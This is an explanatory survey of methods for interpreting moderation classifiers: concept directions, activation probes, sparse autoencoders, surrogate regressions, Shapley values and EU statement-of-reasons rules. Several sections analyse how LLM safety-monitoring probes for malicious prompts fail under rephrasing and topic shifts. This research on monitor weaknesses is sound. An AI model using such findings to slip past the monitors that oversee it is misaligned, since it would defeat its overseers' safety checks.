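More examples do not always make the direction score more reliable. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that the variance of a concept direction falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples used to compute it. But the variance of the direction score often levels off. If an input's derivative is close to 0, a tiny change in the direction can flip the derivative's sign, and the input switches between counting fully toward the score and not counting at all. They found this leveling off in image, tabular and text data, including with a BERT sentiment classifier tested with lists of adjectives.

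Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the examples for one direction and replace the yes-or-no count with the average of Φ(αS(*e*)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the value changes around 0. An input with a derivative of 0 then contributes 0.5, and small changes in the direction change the score only slightly.

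The *t*-test against random concepts also depends on how many directions the analyst draws. In the 2023 study, Civil's direction score was 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for random concepts. With ten directions in each group, *t* would be about 1.3, which is not significant. With 100, it would be about 4.2. Drawing more directions from the same word list can therefore make almost any difference significant, although the extra directions add little new information.

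### Later uses

The three studies tested fairly small classifiers that were typical of their time. Many newer systems use guardrails, which are often larger language models trained to judge whether a text is safe. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared several guardrails with a blocklist of sexual words and found agreement (κ) between 0.25 and 0.50, where 0 is agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. This agreement alone does not show that the guardrails use the words on the blocklist. Two later applications of concept directions to moderation again used RoBERTa.

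Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (*KTCR*, 2024) used concept directions to train a hate-speech classifier. They selected implicit examples by degree of explicitness, trained a larger "teacher" model on them, and used the teacher to adjust how strongly a smaller "student" model responded to implicit hate. On the mostly implicit pandemic dataset, the best F-measure was 72, compared with 61 for the 2022 method. But the version that scored 72 used 8,000 tweets to train the teacher and 3,000 for the student. With 3,000 for each, the F-measure was 61, the same as for the 2022 method. On Wikipedia comments, the student scored from 76 to 89 depending on the version, compared with 82 for the original classifier. The versions that scored 89 were no better than the 2022 method on the pandemic data.

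*KTCR* also gives a puzzling training formula, which adds the absolute cosine between a gradient and the concept direction to the training loss. This cosine is smallest when the two are perpendicular, so minimising it would make the student less sensitive to implicit hate. Garg and colleagues say elsewhere that they minimise 1 minus the cosine, which would make the student more sensitive, as intended.

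In the other application, Aslam and colleagues tested a Wikipedia toxicity classifier with insults, obscenity and neutral text as concepts. When they computed each direction as the difference between the average concept example and the average random example, the direction scores did not vary between runs. With an SVM, the standard deviation was 0.16. However, they took the insults and obscenities from Wikipedia comments and the random examples from tweets, so the directions for those two concepts may partly reflect the difference between Wikipedia and Twitter. Repeating the calculation would reproduce this error. Using non-toxic Wikipedia comments as the random examples would avoid it.

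## Word cues and unlisted features in language-model classifiers

A platform that already runs a large language model can add a moderation classifier with little extra computation. Each layer of the language model, called the host model, produces activations as the model processes a message. These vectors serve the same purpose here as an embedding, and a small classifier trained on them can score the message. Researchers also call this classifier a probe because it has the same form as a probe for capitals or message length, but it predicts the harm label itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers adapted probing, a diagnostic technique, for safety monitoring.

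Simple text statistics offer a way to check whether an accurate probe detects harmful meaning. It may seem to, because a large model's activations contain much more than the words themselves.

### Detectors of malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security* (September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues examined probes that separate malicious chatbot requests from ordinary ones. For seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they trained an SVM on the last layer's activations at the prompt's final token. Accuracy was at least 98.8 percent when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but the probes detected between 0 and 43 percent of the prompts in two collections of malicious prompts not used in training.

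The researchers then trained naive Bayes classifiers on counts of words and short word sequences. Classifiers using single words and word pairs were 84 to 100 percent accurate on the original datasets, and accuracy exceeded 95 percent for most combinations of datasets.

In two further tests, the language model GPT-4o rewrote malicious prompts. It first replaced their harmful content with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, then paraphrased these harmless versions. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the probes classified correctly, with AdvBench before the slash and HarmBench after it. In the last two columns, "harmless" is the correct answer.

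| Host model | Malicious originals | Harmless, same phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0 / 98.6 | 24.4 / 24.5 | 82.7 / 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5 / 99.3 | 20.6 / 21.0 | 96.0 / 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5 / 99.5 | 26.4 / 36.5 | 99.8 / 100.0 |

The probes still flagged most of the harmless versions until the phrasing changed too. A pure keyword detector would have passed them because the harmful words were gone. Vocabulary also seems to matter, since the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of a set of harmless questions that contain alarming words.

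The experiment did not test malicious content in new phrasing. If the probes classified those prompts as harmless too, they would be responding almost entirely to phrasing, but if they flagged them, they would also be detecting something about the content. The paraphrases may also have looked harmless because they shared a style with the harmless training examples, since GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and a language model also wrote the Alpaca instructions used as those examples.

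Probes on the first layer, where the host model has done little to combine words with their context, performed much like those on the last layer. They were 94 to 98 percent accurate on familiar datasets. They detected 23 to 33 percent of new malicious prompts, compared with 34 to 43 percent for probes on the last layer.

Wang and colleagues asked three of the host models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly at least 96.5 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to extract it. But they asked about the original prompts, on which word counts also do well. Asking about the harmless versions would have been a harder test.

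### Matching and beating a word-count baseline

If word counts reach 95 percent accuracy on a dataset, a probe's 99 percent is weak evidence that it detects anything deeper, because only the last four points need another explanation. But the word-count result describes the dataset and does not establish that the probe relies on words. Two classifiers that are each right on 950 of 1,000 prompts can disagree on 100 of those prompts if their mistakes don't overlap. The tests with altered prompts are better evidence about the probes because they measure how the probes respond when the input changes.

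A baseline is more informative on prompts whose words do not reveal the label. The XSTest collection has 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts, with the same alarming words in both groups. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four host models and tested them on kinds of XSTest prompt not used in training. The probes reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931. AUC is the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best text classifier, which used sequences of three to five characters, reached 0.728.

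These probes must use something the text classifier could not learn, but it need not be an understanding of the request. A count-based classifier trained on a few hundred prompts has no information about a word that first appears in the test set. A host model has learned from pre-training that the word resembles others, and the probe can use this information through the model's activations. Better knowledge of individual words could therefore explain part of the gap. A baseline built from averaged pre-trained word vectors would help separate this effect from sensitivity to context.

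The advantage also shrank on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59 to 81 percent of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, but also 29 to 42 percent of its benign prompts that sound harmful. They flagged at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

Tsatsos's results also suggest that the collapse Wang and colleagues found may reflect a misplaced threshold rather than a probe that can no longer tell the classes apart. In Tsatsos's tests, a threshold that caught 90 percent of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic OR-Bench prompts. Scores had shifted between the datasets, but the probes still ranked toxic prompts above benign ones better than chance. Wang and colleagues' new test sets each contained only one class, so their accuracies cannot distinguish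 between the two explanations.

The opposite problem arises when harmful and harmless requests share a topic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 such pairs and tested probes trained on ordinary instructions and broadly harmful requests, using five host models. The probes' AUC was at least 0.996 on the broad task but fell to between 0.701 and 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94 percent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the harmless ones.

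The harmful request still scored higher than its harmless match in 83 to 93 percent of pairs. But if one pair scores 8 and 7 and another, on a less alarming topic, scores 5 and 4, any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request at 5 also blocks the harmless one at 7, even though both pairs are in the right order. Classifiers using only text also lost accuracy on the matched pairs, so the problem is not limited to activations. When Schwarz trained probes on matched pairs instead, the results showed that the three host models tested encode the distinction. The first probes could fit their broad training data largely without using it.

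Topic words can cause similar errors in games. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that baseline probes misclassified players' talk of in-game strategy as real harmful intent.

### Two early features in a toxicity probe

In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues traced a toxicity probe's score back through its host model, Gemma-2-2B. The probe's direction is the average activation for toxic sentences minus the average for non-toxic rewrites of them. At layer 22, the probe was 90 percent accurate on held-out sentences.

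To trace the score, the researchers used a transcoder, a model that reproduces the output of the host model's MLP layers as a sum of a few learned features. They recorded which features were active for each of 100 prompts and used them to predict how far the probe's score lay above or below its threshold. Two features from the earliest layer dominated the prediction. One responds to insults about a person's mental capacity, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. Each was active in about half the prompts and raised the predicted score by more than 17 points.

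Palit and colleagues chose paired sentences so that the probe would detect intent to harm rather than rely on topic words. The sentences in each pair share a topic, but removing toxicity from a sentence often means removing its insults and swear words. A probe could therefore do well on the training data by detecting those words.

The researchers also compared the features behind the probe's score with those behind the next word that the host model generates. They switched off one group at a time on 50 prompts:

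| Features switched off | Approximate number | Average probe score | Prompts with a different next word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 102.52 | 0% |
| Serving only the probe | 190 | 41.28 | 0% |
| Serving only the next word | 347 | 101.82 | 100% |
| Serving both | 166 | 36.50 | 38% |

Switching off the features that contributed only to the probe's score lowered that score by 60 percent without changing any generated words. In the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the same step lowered the score from 0.43 to −0.10, again without changing the next word. A toxicity probe can therefore respond to processing that has little effect on what the host model writes next. For example, a model continuing a moderation report that quotes an abusive message may represent the abuse in detail and still produce a neutral word such as "removed".

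How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. If a platform uses the probe's score to flag users' messages, the features that determine the score explain the flags, and the host model's next word is irrelevant. But if a developer uses the probe to predict whether the host model will write something abusive, the score may change without any change in the model's output.

The separation is less complete than it appears in the second row of the table. The researchers kept only the features that together accounted for 80 percent of the effect on each target. Features in the probe-only group had therefore already shown little effect on the next word, which partly explains why the words did not change. The features kept for both targets lowered the probe's score slightly more than the probe-only features did, and they changed some of the words. The test also covers only the most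 likely next word, so a longer reply might have changed.

### Sparse autoencoders

Word-count baselines, correlation tables and edited messages can test only features that someone has thought of. For example, in Palit and colleagues' probe for reasoning, one learned feature was involved in 71 of the reasoning prompts and none of the simple recall prompts. It responds to choices between two options, such as "formal or casual", which happened to be common in the reasoning dataset. A list of statistics about length, vocabulary and punctuation would probably not have included it. If such a list predicts a classifier's scores poorly, the analyst learns that something is missing but not what it is.

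A sparse autoencoder produces a list of features without anyone proposing them first. It is an additional model that takes an activation vector *x*, converts it into a much longer list of feature activations *h*, and rebuilds the vector from that list. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

*h* = σ(W_enc *x* + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec *h* + b_dec

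loss = ‖*x* − x̂‖² + λ Σ|*h*ᵢ|

The function σ often just replaces negative values with 0. The first part of the loss measures how far the rebuilt vector x̂ is from the original. The second penalises large activations, which pushes most of them to 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction that one feature contributes to the vector.

Suppose activations have two dimensions and the dictionary contains three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third. Both descriptions reconstruct the vector exactly, but the penalty is 2.8λ for the one with two active features and 2λ for the one with a single active feature, so training favours the latter. If many messages lie along the third direction, the autoencoder can lower the penalty by giving that direction its own feature.

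Sparse autoencoders are trained without labels for abuse or anything else, and *Position* (2025) recommends them for discovering unknown features. Researchers disagree about how useful they are and whether individual neurons would serve just as well. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies and found that differences in design, goals and experimental settings make it hard to judge how effective the method is.

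### Qwen-Scope's toxicity classifier

*Qwen-Scope* (2026), published in May by the developers of the Qwen language models, uses learned features directly as a moderation classifier. The team trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of several models. For Qwen3-8B, each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and the dictionary has about 64,000 features. At most 50 or 100 of these features are active for any token.

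The toxicity data covered 13 languages. For each, the team used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to select features and 500 of each for testing. A feature "fires" on a text if its activation exceeds 0 at any token, and its selection score is

Δ = (share of toxic texts on which it fires) − (share of clean texts on which it fires)

The team kept the one to ten highest-scoring features in a layer. The classifier labels a text toxic if any of them fires, so it needs no trained weights. For example, a feature that fires on 85 percent of toxic texts and 5 percent of clean ones has a score of 0.80. On the test set, it would catch 425 toxic texts and wrongly flag 25 clean ones, for an F-measure of 89.5. A second feature can only add flags, some of them wrong, which may be why using more features helped little.

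In English, the F-measure exceeded 90 with both models tested, compared with 66.7 for flagging everything. The team chose the best layer on the test data, which slightly favours the classifier, but choosing the layer with the highest Δ gave nearly the same result. Selecting features using a tenth of the data kept about 99 percent of the performance.

Each flag can be traced to a feature, a layer and a token, which is more detail than an ordinary probe's weights provide. However, *Qwen-Scope* does not compare the classifier with a list of swear words or word counts. Given Palit and colleagues' findings, the selected features may simply detect slurs and expletives, and a word list might do almost as well in English.

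Features selected in English worked well in Russian and French, less well in Arabic and Chinese, and worst in Amharic. Russian uses a different alphabet, so the features cannot depend only on English spellings. They could still track particular words, because a multilingual model may represent swear words similarly across languages. When the team selected features separately for each language, the sets overlapped most in the middle layers and between related languages. The larger model's English features transferred better.

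### OpenAI's comparison with linear probes

*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) compared sparse autoencoder features with ordinary linear probes on a version of GPT-4o. The moderation data were 2,610 passages that OpenAI experts had labelled for harassment, violence and other categories. The ordinary probe used the activations at the last token. The autoencoder method took each feature's highest activation in the passage, kept the 1,000 features that best separated the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to them.

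The autoencoder features gave better results than the ordinary probe on passages like those in the training data. For harassment, just ten features were competitive when the researchers used all the training data. But when they trained on English and tested on other languages, the autoencoder method generalised worse than the probe. The methods differed less in how well they generalised between single messages and conversations.

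Taking the highest value across tokens accounts for much of the gain. It substantially improved results with autoencoder features but worsened them with ordinary activations. If a feature responds to one insult in a 300-token passage, its highest value preserves that response in full. A raw activation dimension mixes many features and can be high for unrelated reasons, so its highest value provides little information. The researchers also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly outperformed the best of these methods.

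### Names for learned features

A sparse autoencoder produces numbered features without names. Usually a person or another language model names each feature by examining the texts on which it is most active and summarising what they have in common. Researchers can check a name by testing whether it predicts where the feature will be active, but this test has the same proxy problem as a probe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that it cannot distinguish a correct name from one that describes something merely correlated with the feature's real role.

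Palit and colleagues describe feature 4345 of the earliest layer in two ways. In their analysis of toxicity, it responds to expletives and slurs. In their analysis of film reviews, they describe it as marking the style of a review, because it was present in 87 of 100 prompts and about equally active in positive and negative ones. At least one of these descriptions must be incomplete, but an analyst who saw only the toxicity data would have no reason to doubt the first.

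Names can also be too general to identify a feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had named by hand and found only 235 different names. The name "plural nouns" applied to 101 features. On average, knowing a feature's name left as much uncertainty as a choice among about seven features. More than half of the notes that experts had added contained qualifications such as "mostly" or "sometimes".

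A feature's name may fit English text but not text in other languages or scripts. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that most checks use a single language, and cites evidence that writing a non-Latin language in Latin letters activates a largely different set of features. A feature could therefore miss messages from players who type Russian or Arabic in Latin letters, even if its name suggests that it covers them.

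The *Qwen-Scope* classifier counts any activation above 0, but feature names usually describe the strongest activations. A feature might respond strongly to slurs and weakly to many other things, and the weak responses would still produce flags. Learned dictionaries are also incomplete, and Palit and colleagues warn that their method cannot show a feature that the transcoder has omitted or merged with another.

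An analyst can test a feature's name by building an engineered feature from it. If the name is "slurs", the analyst can compile a list of slurs and check how closely the feature's activity matches it across ordinary messages. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 messages contain a listed slur, and that the feature fires on 950 of these and on 4,000 of the others. The feature catches almost every message with a listed slur, but 81 percent of the messages it fires on don't contain one. Some of those 4,000 messages may contain misspelled slurs that aren't on the list, in which case the name is sound and the list needs extending. If most of them are harmless, the feature needs a different name.

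## Explaining scores and single decisions with engineered features

A platform acts on the classifier's score, so an analyst can also test how well engineered features predict that score, without using the embedding. Features that predict scores well across a whole platform may still give the wrong reason for a single removal.

### A surrogate model of the score

To build a surrogate model, the analyst runs the classifier on a sample of messages, records the scores, and fits a readable model, usually a linear regression, that predicts the scores from the engineered features. The analyst should report R² on held-out messages. Overfitting is less of a risk here than when 1,024 embedding dimensions predict one feature, because 29 features fitted to 2,545 messages would explain only about 1 percent of the variance by chance.

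The regression has to predict the classifier's score instead of the true label. A regression on labels describes the labellers' judgments, and may give capital letters a large weight even if the classifier lower-cases its input. It also treats the classifier's mistakes as noise, although those are the decisions that users have most reason to appeal.

R², like a correlation, depends on the sample. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the surrogate has an R² of 0.70. Its errors then have a standard deviation of 0.25 × √0.30, or 0.14. Adding many blatantly abusive messages might raise the standard deviation of the scores to 0.40. If the errors stay the same size, R² rises to 0.88, even though the surrogate is no more accurate for any message. An analyst who reports agreement on decisions instead should compare it with the agreement from always guessing the most frequent outcome,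 as with a probe. Reporting the errors separately for messages near the removal threshold is more informative.

### Splitting a score into two parts

With a linear head, the analyst can see exactly how the surrogate relates to the embedding. Let the score be *s* = *b* + *v*·*x*, where *x* is the embedding and *v* holds the head's weights. Regressing every embedding dimension on the features *z* gives

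*x* = *a* + B*z* + *r*

where *a* holds the constants, B the regression weights, and *r* whatever the features do not predict. Substituting this into the score gives

*s* = (*b* + *v*·*a*) + (Bᵀ*v*)·*z* + *v*·*r*

The constant and the middle term together are the score predicted from the features, and the last term, *v*·*r*, is the remainder. Regressing the score directly on the features by least squares gives the same weights, Bᵀ*v*. On the fitted messages, the prediction and the remainder are uncorrelated, so their variances sum to the variance of the score, and R² is the share explained by the features. The split applies to the raw score, before it is converted to a probability.

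The remainder can still depend on the features in ways that a weighted sum can't capture, such as capitals having an effect only in long messages.

Consider again the two-number embedding with the head 0.3*c* + 0.7*h*, where *c* is the capital ratio and *h* measures hostile wording. The analyst has two engineered features, the capital ratio and *i*, which is 1 if the message contains a listed insult and 0 otherwise. Suppose that regressing *h* on them gives 0.05 + 0.20*c* + 0.60*i*. The surrogate is then

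ŝ = 0.035 + 0.44*c* + 0.42*i*

Ana's message has a capital ratio of 0.83 and no listed insult. If its hostile wording is 0.5, the split is as follows:

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.035 |
| Capital ratio, 0.44 × 0.83 | 0.365 |
| Listed insult | 0 |
| **Predicted by the features** | **0.40** |
| Remainder, 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.216) | 0.20 |
| **Classifier's score** | **0.60** |

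If the platform removes messages that score above 0.5, this message is removed because of the remainder. The score predicted from the features is below the threshold, but the wording is more hostile than the features predict, which raises the actual score above it. Such cases would not be unusual. If the errors are roughly normally distributed and of the size given earlier, almost a quarter of messages with a predicted score of 0.40 would score above 0.5.

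As in the earlier example, lower-casing the message would also prevent its removal. The capitals and the unpredicted hostility are both necessary for the removal, so an explanation that mentions only one is incomplete.

### A good fit from proxies

The surrogate also exaggerates the effect of capitals. Its weight for the capital ratio is 0.44, but the head's own weight is 0.3. The extra 0.14 arises because messages in capitals tend to have more hostile wording. Lower-casing Ana's message therefore reduces its score by 0.25, while the surrogate predicts a drop of 0.37.

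A surrogate can fit well even if the classifier uses none of its features. Suppose a head responds only to hostile wording, and the analyst has ten features that each correlate with it at 0.5 but are otherwise unrelated to one another. Each feature alone explains 25 percent of the variance in the scores, but all ten together explain 77 percent, because averaging them cancels much of their separate noise. The surrogate would also fit new messages from the same platform, so held-out data would not show that the classifier ignores these features. To find out which weights reflect features the classifier uses, the analyst has to edit messages and check whether the scores change as the surrogate predicts.

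### Word-level criteria from Reddit removals

Volunteers moderate each of Reddit's communities, called subreddits, and the written rules are often vague. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) used about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed in 2016 and 2017 to try to recover the criteria they applied in practice. They added comments that had stayed up, so that removed comments made up about half of each subreddit's data.

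Their model randomly splits each comment into a phrase and the text around it. BERT scores the two parts separately, and the model adds the scores to predict whether moderators removed the comment. After training, the model can score a phrase on its own. The researchers trained one such model for each of 60 subreddits and used them all to score the same phrases, which were one to nine words long. "Do you speak english" scored 0.94 in r/politics, where people used it to accuse others of being Russian agents, and 0.55 in r/history.

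To see how much the phrase scores explain, they compared several classifiers on 97 subreddits:

| Classifier | Input | F-measure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT | Whole comment | 81 | 0.90 |
| Phrase model | Whole comment, in two parts | 80 | 0.89 |
| Phrase model | Average over three-word windows | 69 | 0.83 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's name | Whole comment | 70 | 0.72 |

The two-part version of the extracted word patterns does effectively replicate the performance of neural moderation models, as Kim and colleagues say, but it still takes the entire comment as input. The three-word version is closer to what a table of phrases can do, and it performs well below BERT. Its F-measure of 69 is only slightly above the 66.7 that flagging every comment in a balanced set would score. Its AUC of 0.83 is better evidence that short phrases contain much of the signal.

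The researchers trained the phrase model on the moderators' removals rather than on BERT's scores, so it is not a surrogate for BERT either. The two models may classify many comments differently.

The word "mod", short for moderator, shows how a criterion can be a proxy. It scored above 0.9 in 12 subreddits, presumably because people often use it when they attack moderators. Kim and colleagues had language models write 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without criticism, and 16 of the 60 classifiers flagged all 50. Artificial phrasing might have contributed, so the researchers also checked real comments. In 16 percent of subreddits, moderators had removed more than 90 percent of the comments in the dataset that contained the word.

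That figure comes from data in which moderators had removed half of the comments. On Reddit as a whole, they typically remove about 5 percent. A word with a 90 percent removal rate in the balanced data is nine times as common in removed comments as in comments that stayed up. At a base rate of 5 percent, moderators would remove about 32 percent of the comments that contain it.

### Ranking 753 features after a Reddit ban

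In June 2020 Reddit closed many communities at once, an event known as the Great Ban. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) compared 753 features of about 16,800 users who had been active in the closed communities. Of these features, 384 came from an embedding averaged over each user's comments. The rest included activity counts, punctuation, word-list scores and estimated personality traits.

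The study predicted how users' behavior changed in the seven months after the ban, not removals. It covered how much they posted, how toxic their comments were and how many communities they took part in. For each, it estimated the share of a group of users that would fall at each of five levels, from a large decrease to a large increase, instead of classifying individuals. The table gives the average error for some feature groups used alone, in the study's own units, where lower is better.

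| Features | Number | Activity | Toxicity | Diversity of communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 384 | 1,025 | 948 | 986 |
| Past activity | 34 | 711 | 1,199 | 1,172 |
| Past toxicity | 24 | 948 | 733 | 1,312 |
| Relations with others | 36 | 795 | 1,188 | 995 |
| Writing style | 81 | 978 | 1,005 | 1,019 |
| All features | 753 | 749 | 830 | 984 |

The embedding was the best single feature group on average, but only by a small margin. For changes in activity and toxicity, a few dozen features that matched the outcome did far better. Part of that advantage arises because the study defines change relative to the user's earlier level. Users who were unusually active or toxic for a few months tend to become less so afterwards, so their earlier level helps predict the change. The toxicity features are also harder to interpret than they seem from their name, because they are themselves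 Detoxify scores.

Tessa and colleagues then divided the features into 69 subgroups and searched for the most useful combination. They kept 22 subgroups for activity, 10 for toxicity and 25 for diversity, which lowered the error by 17, 25 and 20 percent respectively compared with using all 69. These gains are probably a little too large, because the researchers appear to have measured them on the same splits that guided the search. Four subgroups were useful for all three outcomes (mentions and links, trends over time, punctuation, and toxicity), and a third were useful for none.

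In this study, the researchers measure the importance of a subgroup of features by how much the error increases when they leave it out. By that measure, a subgroup that duplicates another looks worthless, even if the model relies on it. Tessa and colleagues say that their results are correlations and do not establish what makes users react as they do.

### The same tweet from different authors

Mosca, Wich and Groh (2021), in *Understanding and Interpreting the Impact of User Context in Hate Speech Detection*, studied what happens inside a classifier when it receives information about a tweet's author. They trained two small networks to label tweets as racist, sexist or neither. One received only the words of the tweet. The other also received the author's vocabulary, collected from all their tweets in the dataset, and a list of users connected to the author by following. With this added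 information, the overall F-measure rose from 82.9 to 87.2, and the F-measure for sexism rose from 70.3 to 83.2.

Both networks end in a layer of 50 numbers, which serves as the tweet's embedding. When the researchers plotted these embeddings in two dimensions, the tweets formed one large cluster without user information and several with it. Some of the smaller clusters contained almost only racist or almost only sexist tweets. Plots of the separate inputs suggest that the tweet author's vocabulary produced most of this structure. On a second dataset, which had less information about users, the tweets stayed in one cluster and the F-measure rose by only one point.

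Mosca and colleagues then tested the network that includes user information on an invented anti-Muslim tweet, changing only its supposed author. The predicted probability of racism was 64 percent for an author with other racist tweets, 19 percent for one with no hateful tweets and 12 percent for one with sexist tweets. The words contributed about the same amount each time. Because this test edits the input, it is direct evidence that the network uses the author's identity, but it covers only one tweet and one author of each kind.

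The network may have learned to recognise particular people. The dataset has about eight tweets per author, and the researchers split it at random, so many authors probably have tweets in both the training and the test data. The vocabulary input also includes words from the test tweets. Testing the network on authors who are not in the training data would show whether the clusters reflect kinds of behaviour or just individuals.

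### Shapley values and correlated features

Mosca and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much words and authors contributed to a message's score. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the message's score and the average score. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021) gives the example of a loan applicant whose predicted default risk is 1.00, compared with an average of 0.53. The Shapley values divide the 0.47 difference among the applicant's features.

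To compute them, the analyst adds the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected score, and averages over every possible order. If *v*(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known, the value of capitals in a model with two features is

φ_c = ½[*v*(*c*) − *v*(none)] + ½[*v*(*c*, *h*) − *v*(*h*)]

Computing Shapley values requires an assumption about the features that are not yet known. The marginal version fills them in with values from other messages, regardless of the known features. The conditional version uses only values that tend to occur together with the known ones. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two versions agree when features are uncorrelated and differ when they are correlated.

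Suppose *c* measures capitals and *h* measures hostile wording, and a head's score is equal to *h*. Both features are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. For a message with *c* = 2 and *h* = 1, the marginal version gives capitals 0 and hostile wording 1, which matches how the head works. In the conditional version, knowing that *c* is 2 raises the expected *h* from 0 to 1, so capitals receive ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5, half the credit, even though the head ignores them. *Feature Importance* (2023) warns that a Shapley value can be large for a feature with no functional link to the outcome.

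The marginal version has a different problem when a classifier receives both an embedding and engineered features, as Cécillon and colleagues' best SpaceOrigin classifiers do. Suppose one embedding dimension is an exact copy of the capital ratio. A linear head could give the ratio a weight of 0.3 and the copy 0, the reverse, or 0.15 each, and every real message would get the same score in all three cases. If Ana's ratio is 0.80 above average, the marginal version credits it with 0.24, 0 or 0.12, depending only on where training put the weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes such splits as somewhat arbitrary.

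Conditional values would give the ratio and its copy 0.12 each, whatever the head's weights. With four copies among the dimensions, the ratio would receive only a fifth of the credit, or 0.048. *Explaining the Unexplained* (2024) points out that a less important feature without near-duplicates can then rank higher. Exact copies are rare, but an embedding with 1,024 dimensions will contain many partial copies. A ranking of engineered features against embedding dimensions therefore depends heavily on how many correlated columns the analyst included.

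The marginal version also evaluates the classifier on impossible inputs. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* gives the example of a person under 16 with a driving licence. An equivalent in moderation would be a capital ratio of 0.83 combined with the embedding of a lower-case message.

An analyst can avoid dividing credit among the embedding's dimensions by treating the whole embedding as a single player, much as Mosca and colleagues treated an author's vocabulary. The split of credit between the embedding and the engineered features still depends on which version the analyst uses.

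### From a dataset to one removal

In *Revealing Hidden Mechanisms of Cross-Country Content Moderation with Natural Language Processing*, Yadav, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to reproduce different countries' moderation decisions on Twitter posts, then used Shapley values to find the most influential words for each country. Such a list can show what kinds of posts a country tends to suppress, but not why a particular post was removed. The post may contain none of the listed words, or it may contain one but have been removed for another reason.

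In the Reddit study, phrases such as "should I use" predicted removal in r/fantasyfootball. The likely reason is a rule against starting separate threads about one's own team. The same sentence might be acceptable in one thread and break the rule in another, but the data do not record which thread a comment belonged to. Kim and colleagues say that a high score for a term does not mean moderators remove comments simply for containing it.

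Explaining a single automated removal requires knowing the message's score, the threshold, and which changes to the message would have brought the score below it. If a person made the final decision, the classifier's score explains only why the message reached that person.

### What a statement of reasons must contain

In the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services that restrict content as illegal or against their terms to give affected users a clear and specific statement of reasons. This covers removing or demoting a post as well as suspending an account. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the Act as in force.

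According to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* and the unofficial guide *Article 17*, the statement has to cover:

- the type of restriction;
- the facts and circumstances on which the provider relied;
- any use of automated means to find the content or make the decision;
- the law or contract term that the content breaks, and why it applies;
- how the user can challenge the decision.

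The statement must also be as precise and specific as reasonably possible, and it must let the user make effective use of the available remedies.

A useful statement would identify Ana's message, cite the rule against insulting other players, explain why "no respect" breaks it in this conversation, and disclose whether a classifier found the message or a player reported it. These requirements do not include a classifier's score, its weights or a list of features. A statement that the message had a capital ratio of 0.83 would not meet them, because it does not cite a rule.

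Engineered features can help when they describe something the rule is about. If the terms prohibit flooding a chat, "you posted this message forty times in ten minutes" is both a feature and a relevant fact. Information about the author is a harder case. If a platform removed the invented anti-Muslim tweet solely because of the network's score, the author's other tweets would have decided the outcome. A statement that mentioned only the tweet's words would arguably omit a circumstance the provider relied on. Article 17 does not specify whether "facts and circumstances" covers such inputs to an automated decision.

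Platforms have not always met even the simpler requirements. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a study of the public database where online platforms submit their statements, found some gains in transparency but continuing compliance problems. In *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), a complaint against Facebook, the German civil-rights group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte argues that a statement must give enough facts to identify the disputed content. The rules may also change. The European Commission opened a call for evidence for its evaluation of the Act on December 4, 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (2026).

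### Classifying from readable features

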